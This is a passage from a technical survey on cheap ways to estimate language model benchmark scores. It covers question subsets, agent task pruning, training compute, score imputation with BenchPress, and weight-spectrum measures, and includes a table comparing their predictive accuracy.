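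In 2024, tinyBenchmarks used this approach to reduce MMLU from about 14,000 questions to 100, with an error of about 2%. For a model with 50% accuracy, a tester would need roughly 400 random questions to get the same precision. In 2025, metabench kept 3% of the questions in six benchmarks. Fluid Benchmarking, also from 2025, chooses questions separately for each model, so a strong model isn't given easy ones.

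*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) improved on the fixed subsets with standard statistics. Its method picks questions that each predict the total score well but overlap little with one another, then fits a regression that also uses pairs of questions. With full results from at least 30 earlier models, the method had smaller errors and ranked models better than tinyBenchmarks, metabench and random sampling on benchmarks that mark answers right or wrong. It still generally did best when whole model families were held out, which matters for choosing between developers.

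When data from very few earlier models were available, the tinyBenchmarks method had smaller errors than the newer method. The newer method also tends to score the weakest models too high and the strongest too low, so Bowyer and colleagues advise against using it for models far outside the range of the earlier ones. This includes a new open model that beats all its predecessors, for which a random sample of questions is safer.

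*Scales++* (2025) doesn't need earlier results because it chooses questions by the kinds of thinking they require. When it used 50 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test, its average error was 2.9%. Small errors are easier to achieve when scores are low. For a model that scores 10%, 50 random questions would give an average error of about 3.4 points.

Agent benchmarks are harder to shrink because they have fewer tasks. Ndzomga kept only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents had solved. This removed 44% to 70% of the tasks and largely preserved the rankings, but predictions of the scores became much less accurate with new scaffolds. Shi and colleagues stopped each run once its outcome looked clear. On SWE-bench Verified, this saved 26% of the steps, and the rank correlation with the full results was 0.991 for 16 agents. These savings are much smaller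 than the hundredfold reductions possible for question-and-answer benchmarks, but unlike any intrinsic measure, both methods have worked in tests on agent tasks.

All of these methods need questions with known answers, or a program that checks the agent's work. If nobody has written a test for a field, loss and intrinsic measures are the only options here that don't require writing one. But writing 100 questions may take less effort than showing that a hidden-state statistic predicts performance in that field.

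### Size and training compute

The shortcut that takes the least work is to look up how a model was trained. For the 11 models in the Cerebras-GPT and OpenELM families, the published parameter and token counts are enough to compare training compute with Diff-eRank.

The table gives each predictor's rank correlation with average accuracy on PIQA and Winogrande. It also gives the typical error (the residual standard deviation) of a straight-line fit of accuracy to the predictor, using logarithms for compute and size. The last column is the number of randomly chosen questions that would give the same standard error at 63% accuracy, the average for these models.

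| Predictor | Rank correlation | Typical error (points) | Equivalent random questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 0.99 | 1.9 | about 640 |
| Reduced loss | 0.88 | 2.6 | about 360 |
| Model size | 0.78 | 4.2 | about 130 |
| Diff-eRank | 0.87 | 4.5 | about 115 |

Ranking the 11 models by training compute gives the right order except for one swapped pair of neighbours. Diff-eRank has the largest typical error, despite its high rank correlation, because its values aren't comparable between the two families. A model's Diff-eRank is about as informative as its answers to 115 questions, which a processor can collect in seconds.

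The comparison makes all four predictors look more accurate than they are, because each line was fitted to the same models it was tested on. Fitting a line also requires accuracy scores for some models, while testing models on a random sample of questions doesn't. But compute's advantage isn't limited to OpenELM. Among the 35 pairs with one OPT and one Cerebras-GPT model, compute is wrong about two on PIQA and Diff-eRank is wrong about seven.

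Compute won't always work this well. These families are fairly old and had broadly similar training, whereas newer models can gain a lot from better data at the same compute. Some developers also don't publish token counts, which are needed to estimate compute. And compute is almost useless for comparing fine-tuned versions of one base model, because fine-tuning adds very little to the total.

### Scores that other people have measured

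Published benchmark scores reflect differences in data and training that compute does not reflect. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) collects 2,604 scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, or 23% of the possible combinations. Its method, BenchPress, estimates the missing scores without running any model.

BenchPress converts each percentage score s to ln(s/(100 − s)), which spreads out scores near 0 and 100. It also puts all the benchmarks on a common scale. It then predicts a score as the sum of four parts: an overall average, an adjustment for how strong the model is, an adjustment for the benchmark, and a correction based on two numbers per model and two per benchmark. The correction can account for a model being, for example, better at coding than expected from its overall strength. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's known scores, the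 median error on the hidden ones was 4.6 points.

They also predicted scores for 27 models using only data from models released earlier, plus a few known scores for the new model. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. The 2.6-point figure is too low because the known scores are counted as predictions with no error. If a model has 22 scores and ten are known, almost half the errors are zero by definition, and the median is close to the smallest of the remaining errors. The 4.6-point figure is a fairer guide to the accuracy of a real prediction.

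When choosing between models, their order matters more than their exact scores. BenchPress correctly ordered 83.8% of pairs of models on the same benchmark, and 92.1% of pairs whose scores were at least five points apart. Diff-eRank correctly ordered about 79% of the cross-family pairs in both comparisons above. These results come from different models and benchmarks, so they don't show which method is better. BenchPress's task was also harder because it predicted scores on individual benchmarks, many of them for reasoning and agents, but it could use other benchmark scores to do so.

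BenchPress's main weakness is that it depends on public scores. Developers supply most of them and use different prompts and settings, and some may have trained on leaked questions. An inflated score would inflate BenchPress's other predictions too. BenchPress also can't predict scores for a private fine-tuned model until somebody has run a few benchmarks on it. Five inexpensive ones are a reasonable start. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found a set of five that predicted the other scores with a median error of 4.55 points, though they chose the set using the same data and counted known scores as having no error.

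*Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses* (2026) compares a new model's responses to a few questions with stored responses from earlier models, then predicts the new model's benchmark score from their scores. The method can use the content of a response as well as whether it was correct, but it needs a large enough collection of earlier models.

### Reading the weights alone

Some measures use only a model's weights, so they don't require running the model or choosing a text or tokenizer. WeightWatcher, a tool that grew out of work by Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney, multiplies each weight matrix by its transpose and fits a power law to the largest eigenvalues of the product. It treats a smaller exponent, within a certain range, as a sign of better training. The user then averages the exponents over the layers.

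The evidence on language models is mixed. A similar weight statistic tracked benchmark scores within the Qwen3.5 family, but differences in model size could explain this, and such statistics are unlikely to identify the best fine-tuned version of a given model. The effective rank of the unembedding matrix can also be computed without any text, but in the 108 models that Kulkarni and colleagues trained, loss predicted performance on new text better. Loss takes only minutes to compute on one processor, so avoiding it saves very little computing time.

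### Comparisons that are missing

Several studies have compared intrinsic measures with loss on the same models. Wei and colleagues used OPT, Cerebras-GPT and OpenELM, Li, Xia and colleagues used Cerebras-GPT, and Shivagunde and colleagues used 90 checkpoints. Kulkarni and colleagues used their 108 small models and also included model size and training settings in the comparison.

There seem to be no published comparisons of hidden-state measures with either small benchmark subsets or predictions from known scores on the same models. However, the weight-based method tested on the Open LLM Leaderboard combines weight spectra with known scores. WeightWatcher and Diff-eRank don't seem to have been compared with each other either.

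Existing data would allow a useful comparison, because at least 35 of the 84 models in BenchPress have public weights. A researcher could compute effective rank and loss for each of these models on the same text, add each measure separately as if it were another benchmark, and see how much the prediction error falls. Repeating this with the models' answers to 100 random questions would show how much each shortcut reduces the error relative to the compute it needs.
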